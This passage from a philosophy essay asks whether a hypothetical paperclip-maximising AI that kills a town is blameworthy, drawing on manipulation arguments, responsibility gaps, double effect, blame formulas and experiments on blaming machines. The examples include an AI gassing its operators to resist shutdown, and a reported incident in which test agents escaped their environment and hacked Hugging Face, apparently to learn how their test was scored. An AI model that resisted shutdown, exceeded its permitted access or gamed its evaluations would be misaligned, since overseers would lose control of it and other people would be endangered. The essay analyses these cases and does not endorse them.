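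McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* calls Frankfurt's argument highly controversial, but many philosophers accept some version of it. They ask instead whether an action comes from the agent in the right way. The rest of the AI's plea is that its action fails this test because other people gave it its goal.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

The best-known arguments of this kind concern humans in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Derk Pereboom imagines four versions of Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Every version meets the conditions that philosophers often set for responsibility. Plum acts in character and on desires he endorses, he responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. The cases differ in how he came to reason so selfishly, and each has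 a rough counterpart for the factory AI.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | A counterpart for the factory AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates | Engineers change its goal just before it considers the reservoir |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Designers wrote the goal into it before switching it on |
| 3 | His home and community trained him when he was too young to resist | Its makers rewarded it for paperclips until it wanted nothing else |
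| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe | The goal emerged from training, although nobody intended it |

Most people judge that Plum is not responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that it makes no relevant difference if the neuroscientists do their work years earlier, so he is not responsible in the second case either. The third replaces the neuroscientists with less strange causes, and the fourth has causes of the same kind at work everywhere. If $R_n$ is how responsible Plum is in case $n$, the comparisons between neighbouring cases give

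$$R_1 = R_2 = R_3 = R_4$$

and the judgement that $R_1 = 0$ does the rest. Pereboom concludes that nobody in a deterministic universe deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one case. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can put together a zygote in a woman called Mary that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie deliberates rationally and controls himself well, and never learns of Diana's plan. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the steps that such arguments usually follow. Applied to Ernie, they are:

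1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from any other normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Ernie resembles the factory AI more closely than Plum in the first case does, because neither Ernie nor the AI had an earlier self for anyone to interfere with. But Diana foresees every result of her work, while the AI's makers, Bostrom's well-meaning programmers, did not foresee even the main one. People also disagree about the argument's first step. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the argument.

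Humans don't choose their genes or early upbringing. No agent, human or AI, could choose its very first goal for a reason, because it would need a standard for choosing, and that standard would already be something it cared about. So if not having chosen its goal is enough to excuse an AI, the same excuse applies to a human murderer. Pereboom accepts a conclusion of this sort. Anyone who wants to excuse the AI and still blame the murderer has to find a relevant difference between them.

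Unlike the factory AI, a child usually acquires many values, which can conflict. A man whose family taught him to despise outsiders may also have learned to be fair, and may one day notice that the two conflict. The factory AI has only one final goal, so it has no other value by which to criticise that goal. But this is a fact about the AI as it is now, and it would be true even if the AI had somehow chosen paperclips as its goal.

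### Whether the AI endorses its goal

Frankfurt thinks an agent's responsibility depends on its present relation to its desires, however it came to have them. People have desires about their own desires. One drug addict may hate his craving, while another is delighted with it. Frankfurt thinks the second addict takes the drug freely, even though he could not stop, because he endorses the desire that moves him. On this view, Plum may be responsible in all four cases, and so may Ernie.

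The factory AI may not endorse its goal in this sense. It wants to keep the goal, which is a desire about a desire, but only because keeping it leads to more paperclips. As in Häggström's example, it would give up the goal if that led to more paperclips. By contrast, a mother who endorses her love for her daughter would probably refuse a pill that ended it, even if the girl's new guardians promised to look after her better than the mother could.

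Frankfurt uses the term "wantons" for creatures that do not care which of their desires move them. He includes animals and very young children, and says a wanton can be very good at reasoning. The uncomprehending version of the factory AI seems to be a wanton. The comprehending version can discuss whether its goal is worth having, but nothing in its definition requires it to care which goal it has, except insofar as this affects how many paperclips get made. It could be called as wholehearted as an agent can be, since it has no conflicting desires, but a person who has settled an inner conflict seems to have endorsed the result in a way that the machine has not.

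Whichever answer is right, Frankfurt would give it both for a goal that designers set on purpose and for one that emerged by accident. Many people see this as a weakness. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the example of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner in which a community conditions its citizens from childhood to want only what they can have. They are thoroughly satisfied with their desires, and the founder calls the place the freest on Earth. Kane thinks their wills are not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that parents create many of their children's purposes too, and that Walden Two may seem wrong because its founder has so much power.

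### Goals with the wrong history

Philosophers who think that an agent's past matters often appeal to another pair of Mele's cases. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but had doubts about it, so he freely set out to get rid of them. He succeeded, and today he kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when psychologists erased her values while she slept and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She is surprised to wake up wanting to kill a neighbour, but she sees no good reason to refrain and kills him that afternoon. The two have similar values and abilities when they kill, yet many people blame only Chuck.

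A common explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess and change her own values. This would excuse the factory AI if it had once run the town's waterworks and cared about the residents, until engineers replaced its goal overnight. Its indifference would then be no more its own than Sally's cruelty is hers. But an AI that had wanted only paperclips from the start would have had no earlier values to bypass. De Marco and Cyr make the same point about Ernie, who had no earlier values because Diana finished her work before he was born.

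It can be hard to tell which of these descriptions fits a trained machine. If a language model had picked up something like concern for people from human writing, and later training that rewarded results left it wanting only paperclips, its history would be a little like Sally's. If no agent with values of its own existed until training ended, its history would be more like Ernie's.

In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) distinguishes among Pereboom's cases by whether the manipulators mask Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons. A mask blocks a disposition or ability without removing it, as bubble wrap keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists in the first case mask Plum's ability, much as handcuffs mask a paramedic's ability to save a patient, but that those who programmed him at birth do not. This argument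 could excuse an AI whose operators interfered while it was deciding about the reservoir. It does not excuse one that simply has the goal its designers built in, though that AI may lack the ability to act on moral reasons altogether.

Other philosophers think that manipulation excuses because somebody else intended the action. On that view, the factory AI would have a better excuse if its makers chose the goal than if the goal emerged from training by accident, which is a difficulty because the machine could be identical in both cases. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in much the same way. If Natalie has an excuse, it cannot be that somebody intended her to kill. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like hers still favour the views that focus on the manipulator. De Marco disagrees, and concludes that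 these cases give people who rely on bypassing no reason to change their view. An AI that got its goal by accident would be in Natalie's position if the accident replaced better values.

In *My Way* and other work, John Martin Fischer holds that responsibility requires more than freedom from interference, and that people become responsible partly by taking responsibility, as they learn while growing up that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), his reply to Mele, defends a positive historical condition of this kind and argues that compatibilists, who think responsibility is possible in a deterministic universe, can answer the zygote argument. Ernie can meet such a condition because he had a childhood. The uncomprehending version of the factory AI cannot, wherever its goal came from. The comprehending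 version knows that its choices affect the town and could say that the residents may fairly resent it, but it is unclear whether saying so accurately amounts to taking responsibility.

### McKenna's answer to Pereboom

Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, does not look for a difference between Plum's four cases, because he thinks Pereboom can adjust the story to remove any difference a compatibilist finds. He starts with the fourth case, in which Plum is an ordinary man who can feel remorse or pride, resents insults, and had a normal moral education. McKenna argues that an open-minded person should not assume that this Plum is responsible, since that is what the argument is about, but should not assume that he isn't either. If the four cases really are alike, we should be just as uncertain about the first.

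So McKenna claims only that it is not clear that the Plum with the button lacks responsibility, which is enough to block the argument. Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should also be willing to learn from clearer cases, and that the first case is clearer than the fourth. McKenna admits that the first case counts for something, but he thinks that real lives count too. He gives the example of Ann, whose childhood was dominated by a parent slowly dying while undergoing an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that nobody should waste their life, and has lived accordingly. Ann did not choose what formed her, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for how she lives.

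This is a good reason to doubt that being made by others is in itself an excuse. But it does little to support blaming the factory AI, because McKenna's case depends on Plum being a complete moral agent. He insists that compatibilists should describe the manipulated man in full, so that nobody mistakes him for a puppet. The comprehending version of the AI lacks remorse and has never regulated its behaviour by moral reasons. Plum's only possible excuse is his origins, whereas the AI's incapacity would excuse it even if its origins were ordinary.

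McKenna also suggested in 2004 that if someone suddenly replaces a person's values, that person may still be fully responsible for what they then do. They may be responsible for fewer things than the rest of us, though, because they did not help to form their own character. If the factory AI is blameworthy at all, it seems the town could likewise blame it for taking the water, but not for having the goals that led it to do so.

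Who is doing the blaming may also matter. Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will murder someone in it, and who then blames Ernie. This seems outrageous, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. Matt King replies that God's blame is especially wrong, which Ernie's innocence could not explain, since it would rule out blame from anyone. Perhaps God is too involved in the murder to complain about it. The engineers who gave the factory AI its goal would be in a similar position if they blamed it for the empty reservoir, even if the residents' relatives were entitled to blame it.

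### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". The designer of an ordinary machine decides what it will do and can answer for its behaviour, while the operator can answer for how they use it. A learning machine acquires some of its rules after the designer has finished building it, and there may be nobody who can predict or control what it does with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument as saying that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. If the machine is not a moral agent either, nobody can be blamed for what it does.

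In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Blaming its programmers seems unfair if they warned that it might choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the more this is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Blaming the officer who sent it seems unfair if the officer could not control its choice of target. Blaming the aircraft seems pointless, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because he thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

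It seems hardest to blame anyone when training produces a goal that nobody wanted. Designers who deliberately build an AI to maximise paperclips know its goal, even if they have not thought through what it will do. When the goal is an accident, they may not know what it is. Still, people can be to blame for a harm they did not foresee in detail, as a driver who causes a crash while reading a text message is. If developers know that their methods sometimes produce goals they did not intend, they have a duty to check for such goals.

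How much checking they owe depends partly on the stakes. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of the harm multiplied by the size $L$ of the loss:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose that a month of further tests would cut the chance of the factory AI killing the town's 10,000 inhabitants from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. On average, the tests would save

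$$10{,}000 \times (0.001 - 0.0001) = 9$$

lives. A month's delay in making paperclips is a small price for that. The formula leaves out a lot, including whether the residents agreed to the risk, but it shows why "it probably won't happen" is a poor defence when so many people could die.

Inexperience is a better defence, but it does not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and found that it spread much faster than expected. The computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether this was negligent, given how little anyone then knew about worms. Nobody would accept the excuse today. Similarly, the makers of an early learning machine might have said they did not know it could acquire its own goal, but developers have now been reading for more than twenty years about the thought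 experiment of an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips.

Blame is sometimes hard to assign because many people contributed to the harm. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The software contained errors, the makers tested it too little and exaggerated its reliability, and one operator had learned to ignore its cryptic error messages because they were so frequent. Leveson and Turner, who studied the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Individuals can still be to blame, since many of those involved could have acted differently, and a company can be answerable for how it organised their work.

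There could still be a real gap in responsibility. A careful team might take every reasonable precaution and, through very bad luck, still build the factory AI. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, just as nobody does after an earthquake. The law can still make the team pay for the harm, as many legal systems do with even a careful keeper of a tiger. People who find such a gap unacceptable can follow Sparrow and conclude that nobody should build the machine.

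### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and told the police. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills in an environment it thought was closed, and they had got out. California later said in a complaint that there were about 700 agents and that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

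Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to do this. Hugging Face believed that they were trying to get the answers to their test. The independent evaluator METR investigated and, in an August 2026 report, judged that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Either way, the agents seem to have pursued an aim by means their makers never intended. The case resembles the version of the story in which the goal emerges unintended, although these agents were not paperclip maximisers and did far less harm than the AI in the story. It also shows how people assign responsibility when that happens.

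Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference several times that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI had called two of its most capable models responsible for the attack. "Responsible" can mean only that the models caused it, but "rogue" suggests more, since people usually use the word for someone who ought to have obeyed.

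On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no AI system. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with shared community rights. It wants a court to order changes at the company, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

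None of this depends on OpenAI having wanted the attack. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The answer to the responsibility gap is the same here as for the driver. The company could not have predicted this particular break-in, but it allegedly knew that something like it might happen. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents dozens of times, this answer is strong, at least for incidents after the first few.

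OpenAI replied that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes a spokesman who said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Fortune partly supports him, reporting that Anthropic searched its own records after the break-in and found three unrelated cases of its agents doing the same thing. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weaker defence against the charge of negligence, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory has identified.

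### Whether blaming the AI leaves less blame for people

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) describes a press conference about the suit at which Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He worried that blaming the agents would reduce the blame placed on the company.

That worry makes sense for money, but blame need not be divided the way damages are. If a court awards ten million dollars in damages and makes one defendant pay three million, the others owe only seven. But someone who hires a killer is not half as guilty as someone who kills alone, and the killer is no less guilty for having been hired. Under Brink's formula for what a wrongdoer deserves, we can work out the employer's share without first subtracting the killer's. Similarly, the engineers who rushed the factory AI into service are equally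 careless whether the AI is a moral agent or a bomb with a timer.

A later agent's free choice sometimes reduces an earlier person's responsibility. A driving instructor is not to blame when a former pupil drives drunk ten years later, because the instructor taught the pupil to drive safely and had no particular reason to expect this. Makers who gave an AI a dangerous goal cannot point to its independence to excuse themselves in the same way, because its independence is part of what they made. The comparison would better fit makers who gave an AI decent values and released it after careful tests, if somebody else then retrained it.

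Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written after the summer's incidents, that systems which make their own decisions are responsible for their choices. He thinks people are too quick to look for a human scapegoat when no particular human's decision explains what happened. He still gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility", and accepts that negligence by the agent's operators could shift the balance of blame. His theory traces which part of a system controlled which decision, and it uses "promise" so broadly that a door handle promises to open a door. An agent can therefore be responsible in Burgess's sense without deserving blame.

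Our intuitions may mislead us here. De Marco and Cyr report a suggestion that people who blame a manipulator wrongly infer that the victim must be innocent. We can test this by changing the story so that nobody could blame the manipulator, for instance by making Diana "stark raving mad", or by leaving the manipulator out, as in Natalie's case. If Ernie still seems innocent when Diana is mad, then blaming Diana is not the reason he seems innocent. The same test is useful for the factory AI. Someone who excuses the AI only when its makers were reckless is probably reacting to the makers, since the AI is the same whether they were reckless or careful.

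People may also make the opposite mistake of seeing the agents as the culprits and forgetting to ask who trained them, whatever the correct theory of blame. A company has an obvious interest in encouraging this. Bonta's complaint describes OpenAI's models as cheating, deceiving their monitors and behaving in "malicious" ways, which is how people talk about wrongdoers. But he uses these descriptions as evidence against the company, much as a court might hear that a dog was vicious when deciding whether its owner should have kept it on a lead.

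## Harm that the agent foresees but does not want

The factory AI knows that its plan will kill the town's residents, but killing them is not its aim. Foreseeing a harm is different from intending it. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it may hurt, but she is not trying to cause pain. She would be pleased if the patient felt none, whereas a torturer using the same drill would be disappointed, because he intends the pain.

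Many moral theories give this difference some weight. The best-known example is the doctrine of double effect, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) summarise in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The doctrine permits an action if the agent intends the good effects, does not intend the bad effects either as an end or as a means, and the good effects outweigh the bad ones.

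Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In a second version, the side track loops back toward the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley from reaching them. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable here, although the same number die. If the man jumped clear, the plan would still work in the first version but fail in the second.

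Defenders of the doctrine often say that someone who intends a harm has to adjust their actions to bring it about. If the man on the loop began to struggle free, whoever pulled the lever would have a reason to hold him down. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, answer that the man dies in both versions.

The factory AI has no reason to keep the residents in town, since its plan would go ahead unchanged if they all left the night before. But the doctrine of double effect forbids the plan anyway, because 900 million paperclips do not outweigh 10,000 lives. At most, the lack of intention makes the act less bad than a deliberate massacre. Even that is doubtful, because we tend to be lenient about foreseen harm partly because the agent cares about the victim and tries to limit the damage, as a dentist does by offering an anaesthetic. The factory AI would choose at random between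 the town's water and seawater if both yielded the same number of paperclips.

### Whether the AI intends the deaths

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a test of intention that applies to machines as well as people. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have become just as good for the agent had the same outcome been guaranteed under it.

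In the drought, the factory AI can make 900 million paperclips by keeping all the water or 100 million by sending it all to the town. If someone guaranteed it 900 million paperclips either way, it would have no reason to keep the water, so it intends the paperclips. Suppose instead that the residents would die of something else even if they got the water. The AI would still make 800 million fewer paperclips by sending it to them, so it would keep the water. It therefore does not intend their deaths.

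The full definitions are more complicated, because an agent can have several reasons for one act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. Either death would be reason enough for him, so he would still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway. The simple test therefore wrongly implies that he intends neither death. Under the full definition, he intends the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were certain to happen anyway, would leave him no reason to plant the bomb, and that set contains both deaths. Ward and colleagues object that under this definition an agent can still intend things it does not believe it can influence, and they amend it to rule this out.

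In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their test, he does not intend to destroy the car. But they also mention a broader legal notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. By that standard, Bob intends to destroy the car and the factory AI intends to kill the townspeople.

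The verdict also changes if people get in the AI's way. Suppose two operators are about to switch it off, and it fills the control room with poisonous gas. Ward and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a robot resists being switched off because it has to stay on to fetch coffee. They count the resistance as intentional because the robot would not resist if it were going to stay on anyway. Similarly, the factory AI would not release the gas if the operators were already dead. It bears them no more ill will than it bears the residents, but it intends their deaths as a means. The doctrine of double effect would forbid this even if the AI were making medicines.

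One might object that the AI only wants the operators not to press the switch, and that their deaths are incidental. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same difficulty with the loop version of the trolley problem. If their model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, then whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision would stop the trolley even if he survived. If the model treats them as one event, the same person intends his death. They suggest that the second model suits someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is awkward for machines, because a superintelligent planner could imagine the two separately and might therefore count as intending fewer deaths than a stupid planner that did the same thing.

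The operators are an easier case than the man on the loop because their deaths alone would keep them from pressing a switch, whatever the cause. The man's death alone would not stop the trolley, which would keep going if he died of a heart attack beside the track. The operators' deaths therefore count as intended even if the model distinguishes them from the gassing.

Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms the AI can use describes a case closer to the loop. The AI needs people's bodies, which would be just as useful if the people were already dead. So by the test, it intends to take people apart but not to kill them. This hardly seems to make the act any better, which suggests that the test misses part of what is wrong with using people as a means. Real maximisers might also seldom kill purely as a side effect, because residents who would fight for their reservoir are obstacles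 too.

People do not always use the word "intentionally" in line with these definitions. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes the chairman as saying that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants profits. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) gives the results for 78 people. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

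People's judgments about the chairman may not carry over to machines, even though he is very like a paperclip maximiser with profit in place of paperclips. They might not say that the factory AI killed the town intentionally. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments on how people judge the good and bad consequences of what humans and robots do. When the stories described the agent in mental terms, people rated bad consequences as more intentional than good ones for a human but not for a robot, though they held the robot more morally responsible for the bad ones. When the researchers removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility, people rated good consequences as more intentional than bad ones for both humans and robots.

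### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness, which runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how much more likely the agent's action made the harm, and on what it would have cost to do something else. The first part is

$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\; P(\text{harm} \mid a) - P(\text{harm} \mid a')\bigr)$$

where $a$ is what the agent did, $a'$ is something else it could have done, and $P(\text{harm} \mid a)$ is the probability, judged beforehand, that $a$ would lead to the harm. If the alternative was no safer, $\delta$ is zero. The degree of blameworthiness is then

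$$B = \max_{a'}\; \delta \times \frac{N - \max\bigl(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\bigr)}{N}$$

Here $c(a)$ is the expected cost of an action, so $c(a') - c(a)$ is the extra cost of the alternative. If the alternative has a lower expected cost, the extra cost is set to zero. $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost excuses the agent. The final value is the highest result across all the alternatives.

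The cost term accounts for cases like that of another Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Bob's choice fully determined whether Tom died, so $\delta$ is 1, but we do not usually blame people for refusing to sacrifice their own lives.

Suppose the residents will die with probability 0.95 if the factory AI converts the land, and with probability 0.05 if it spares the land, perhaps because of the drought. Then $\delta = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Sparing the land means making fewer paperclips, and we might count the forgone paperclips as a cost of 80. With $N = 100$ and $N = 1000$, the results are

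$$0.9 \times \frac{100 - 80}{100} = 0.18 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times \frac{1000 - 80}{1000} = 0.828$$

If forgone paperclips don't count as a loss at all, the degree of blame is 0.9. So the same machine, doing the same thing with the same foresight, can be almost blameless or almost entirely to blame, depending on how heavily we count the forgone paperclips.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this freedom, writing that the choice of costs "depends in part on the modeler" and that how much a cost should reduce blame is somewhat subjective. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, add that one can use either the agent's own view of the costs or society's. If we use the factory AI's view, its single-mindedness becomes an excuse, because giving up paperclips would mean losing the only thing it wants. A thief could similarly plead that leaving the necklace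 behind would have caused him great distress. To reject these excuses, we must first decide that other people's lives and property matter more than the paperclips or the thief's feelings, and the formula provides no way to decide that.

A similar choice is whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is driving safely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the beliefs he ought to have had. The choice matters less for the factory AI, whose forecasts are accurate.

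Even their definition of intention can require a moral judgement. In one example, a man can save Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or save only George, which will not. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the definition counts him as intending to save George but not to protect his shoes. It counts him as intending both only if we include the more moral choice of saving two people among the alternatives.

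The formula also does not test whether the agent is a moral agent. It gives the uncomprehending, comprehending and conscious versions of the factory AI the same score, because it does not include moral concepts or feelings. A very simple program that used a table of probabilities to pick one of two buttons could get that score too. The formula leaves out the abilities that Brink says responsibility depends on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might call what they measure responsibility, not blameworthiness. In the ordinary trolley case, they count the person who pulls the lever as fully blameworthy for the one death, though some people would not blame that person at all.

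Intention does not affect the score either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat it as a separate part of moral responsibility because they think it is unclear how to combine the two. So if the probabilities and costs were the same, the AI could get the same score for gassing the operators as for draining the reservoir.

The score can also fall close to zero when many agents cause a harm together. Suppose 100 factory AIs share the reservoir, any ten of them can empty it, and each correctly expects at least ten others to do so. None of them makes much difference alone, so $\delta$ is close to zero for each, even though together they kill the townspeople. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the same problem using 100 fishermen who empty a lake of fish. They first calculate how blameworthy the group is, which depends partly on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate, so machines that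 could easily exchange messages would have little excuse. They then divide the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

### Experiments on blaming machines

Several psychologists and philosophers have asked people to judge machines that cause harm. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 people in the United States. Each read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with a dry season that left many people seriously ill, or with heavy rain that diluted the fertiliser so nobody was harmed.

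Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives each factor's effect size as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explains, leaving out variation explained by the other factors.

| What varied | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
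| Whether anyone came to harm | 0.018 | 0.002 (not significant) |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, company or robot | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.038 |

Participants' blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on anything else. Even when he knew, they tended not to think he wanted it, so they were blaming him for a harm he foresaw and accepted. The factory AI foresees and accepts the residents' deaths in much the same way.

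When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than a robot whose fertiliser happened to do no harm. Stuart and Kneer call this second result an "inverse outcome effect", because worse outcomes usually lead people to blame humans more. They prefer the explanation that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, so they look for a human who is really responsible once somebody has been hurt. People have less need to look when nobody has been hurt.

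Stuart and Kneer consider two other explanations. People may use blame to teach the robot after a near miss but its makers after a disaster. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which would be pointless with a robot if unplugging it does not deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer note that this last explanation does not account for the high ratings when no harm occurs. The effect also needs more testing, because only about 43 people read each version of the story, and the difference between harmful and harmless robots was barely significant when the robot knew ($p = 0.047$) and not significant when it didn't ($p = 0.078$).

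In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. On average, they rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale.

Other experiments have found larger differences in how people judge humans and machines. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked 316 people about dilemmas like the trolley case. People expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz showed people drawings of the robot. Participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot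 more for doing nothing than for sacrificing someone, but blamed a human more for the sacrifice. This difference between robot and human disappeared when the robot looked like a person.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Jarvis study, in which the robot's knowledge mattered a great deal and a worse outcome reduced the blame.

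Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the stories. Nearly everyone agrees that knowingly polluting drinking water is wrong, but people are less sure what a robot should do about a runaway train. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. In its studies, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and it made no difference whether the agents were humans or machines. People may therefore blame humans and machines alike when they apply the same norm to both.

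*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to the paperclip maximiser, in which a user asks an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The study compared this with a version in which the user orders the hacking and another in which the AI sets out to gain influence and decides for itself that it needs money. About 160 people each rated the blame for one version on a scale from 0 to 100.

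| Who chose the goal and the means | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful means itself, but whether it had also chosen the goal made little difference. This fits poorly with the defense that the factory AI is innocent because someone else gave it its goal. However, the AI takes money from the customers' hacked accounts as a means of carrying out its task, so this harm is not a side effect.

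Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the banks. The human's blame averaged 94, so people judged a human more harshly than a machine for the same choice. In another experiment, the researchers added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored the results. This lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's ratings largely unchanged.

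Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens when the law does not let people blame the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as an AI deleting a business's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it.

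One juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Part of this happened only because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%, and after adjusting for that, the figure was 27%. A juror who blames an AI may therefore end up reducing the victim's compensation.

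### What popular judgement can establish

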